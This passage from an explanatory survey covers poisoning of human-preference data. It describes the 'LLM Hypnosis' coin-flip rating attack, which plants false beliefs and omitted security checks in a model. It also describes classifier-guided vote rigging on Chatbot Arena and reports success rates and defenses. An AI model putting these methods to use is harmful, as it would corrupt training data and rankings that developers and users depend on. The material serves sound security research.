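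In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) analyzed attackers who add comparisons to force a model to adopt a complete target policy, meaning a full set of probabilities for its answers. According to Yang and colleagues, the number of added comparisons the attackers need grows in proportion to the size of the honest dataset.

### One user with a thumbs-up button

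Anyone with an account can rate a chatbot's answers, and a program can do it as often as the developer allows. But users normally can't write the answers, which limits what they can add to the training data. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found a way around this limit in *LLM Hypnosis*. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and give one of two statements, one true and one false. The attacker then clicks thumbs up if the model gives the false statement and thumbs down if it gives the true one. When the developer trains on these ratings, the model learns to prefer the false statement even without the coin-flip instruction.

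They tested this on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with claims about an imaginary animal called a wag. The attacker supplied 10% of the 2,000 ratings in the training set, and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users. Before this training, the model chose the false claim on multiple-choice questions 5% of the time. Afterward, it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker had also added the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

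In an experiment with false financial news, Hillel and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned and ordinary ratings separately. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings, as it did for the triggers that Souly and colleagues planted. With 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. This is probably because ordinary ratings are about other subjects, so an attacker can dominate one topic without flooding the whole dataset, as in the phishing example.

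The attack was much less successful when the model had to answer in its own words. For the imaginary animals and the false news, it had no effect in tests with up to 5,000 ratings, even when 40% were poisoned. With 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, the model gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant. With 200 poisoned ratings out of 2,000, the model left out a security check in 60% of its solutions. Most of these experiments used KTO, a training method designed for single ratings. With DPO, the effect was only around 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones, so the main results may depend heavily on the training method.

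The experiments vary the number of poisoned ratings and the label share, but not the labeler share, because the simulated ratings have no user attached. A developer who trains on ratings without user information can't limit how many each account contributes, check how many different people support an unusual claim, or delete the rest of an attacker's ratings after discovering one. Meta's user-level filter for BlenderBot 3 needed records that link feedback to users.

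### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

Preference labels also determine how language models rank on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into Bradley–Terry scores. A high rank is valuable publicity, so developers have an incentive to cheat.

The obvious way to promote a model is to work out when it is one of the two being compared and always vote for it. The site had over 190 models, so a given model appeared in only about 1% of comparisons, and moving it up a single place could take more than 10,000 votes.

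Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient method. All the scores are calculated together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target model's position. For example, if the model just above the target loses a vote, its score falls. The attacker trains a classifier to recognize models by their writing, predicts how each possible vote would change the ranking, and casts the one that helps the target most.

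They tested this in a simulation based on 1.7 million past votes, to avoid disturbing the real leaderboard. The simulation varied the number of rigged votes, and therefore their share of the labels, but not the number of voters. When the attacker knew which models were being compared, 20,000 votes (1.3% of the total) raised the target by about ten places, compared with about four for the obvious method. In some cases, a few hundred votes changed a rank. Even when the target never appeared in the new comparisons, it rose by five or six places.

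A small share can have this much effect because neighboring models may be nearly tied. On the site's scale, a model that leads another by ten points should beat it only 51.4% of the time. Close election polls were easy to overturn for the same reason.

A more realistic test used 25 models and a classifier that sometimes misidentified them. The target rose by an average of five places when the attacker had the past votes and three when the attacker had only the published scores. Votes cast by other people during the attack gave little protection. In the larger simulation, 100,000 of them reduced the target's rise by about one place.

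Some defenses look for suspicious voters, so they need a record of who cast each vote. One suspends users who give the same response many times in a row, and it removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who abstained whenever the target was absent. Another compares each user's votes with the normal pattern. It caught the new method at first, but when the attacker made about 20% of the votes look normal, detection accuracy fell to 20% while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. Sybil accounts would weaken both defenses.

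Min and colleagues therefore tried a filter that discards surprising votes regardless of who cast them. At its strictest, it dropped every vote against a model that had more than a 70% chance of winning, based on past scores. The target still rose six or seven places. Such a filter also discards honest votes, since a model with a 75% chance of beating an opponent should lose a quarter of their comparisons. With those losses removed, it would appear to win every time.
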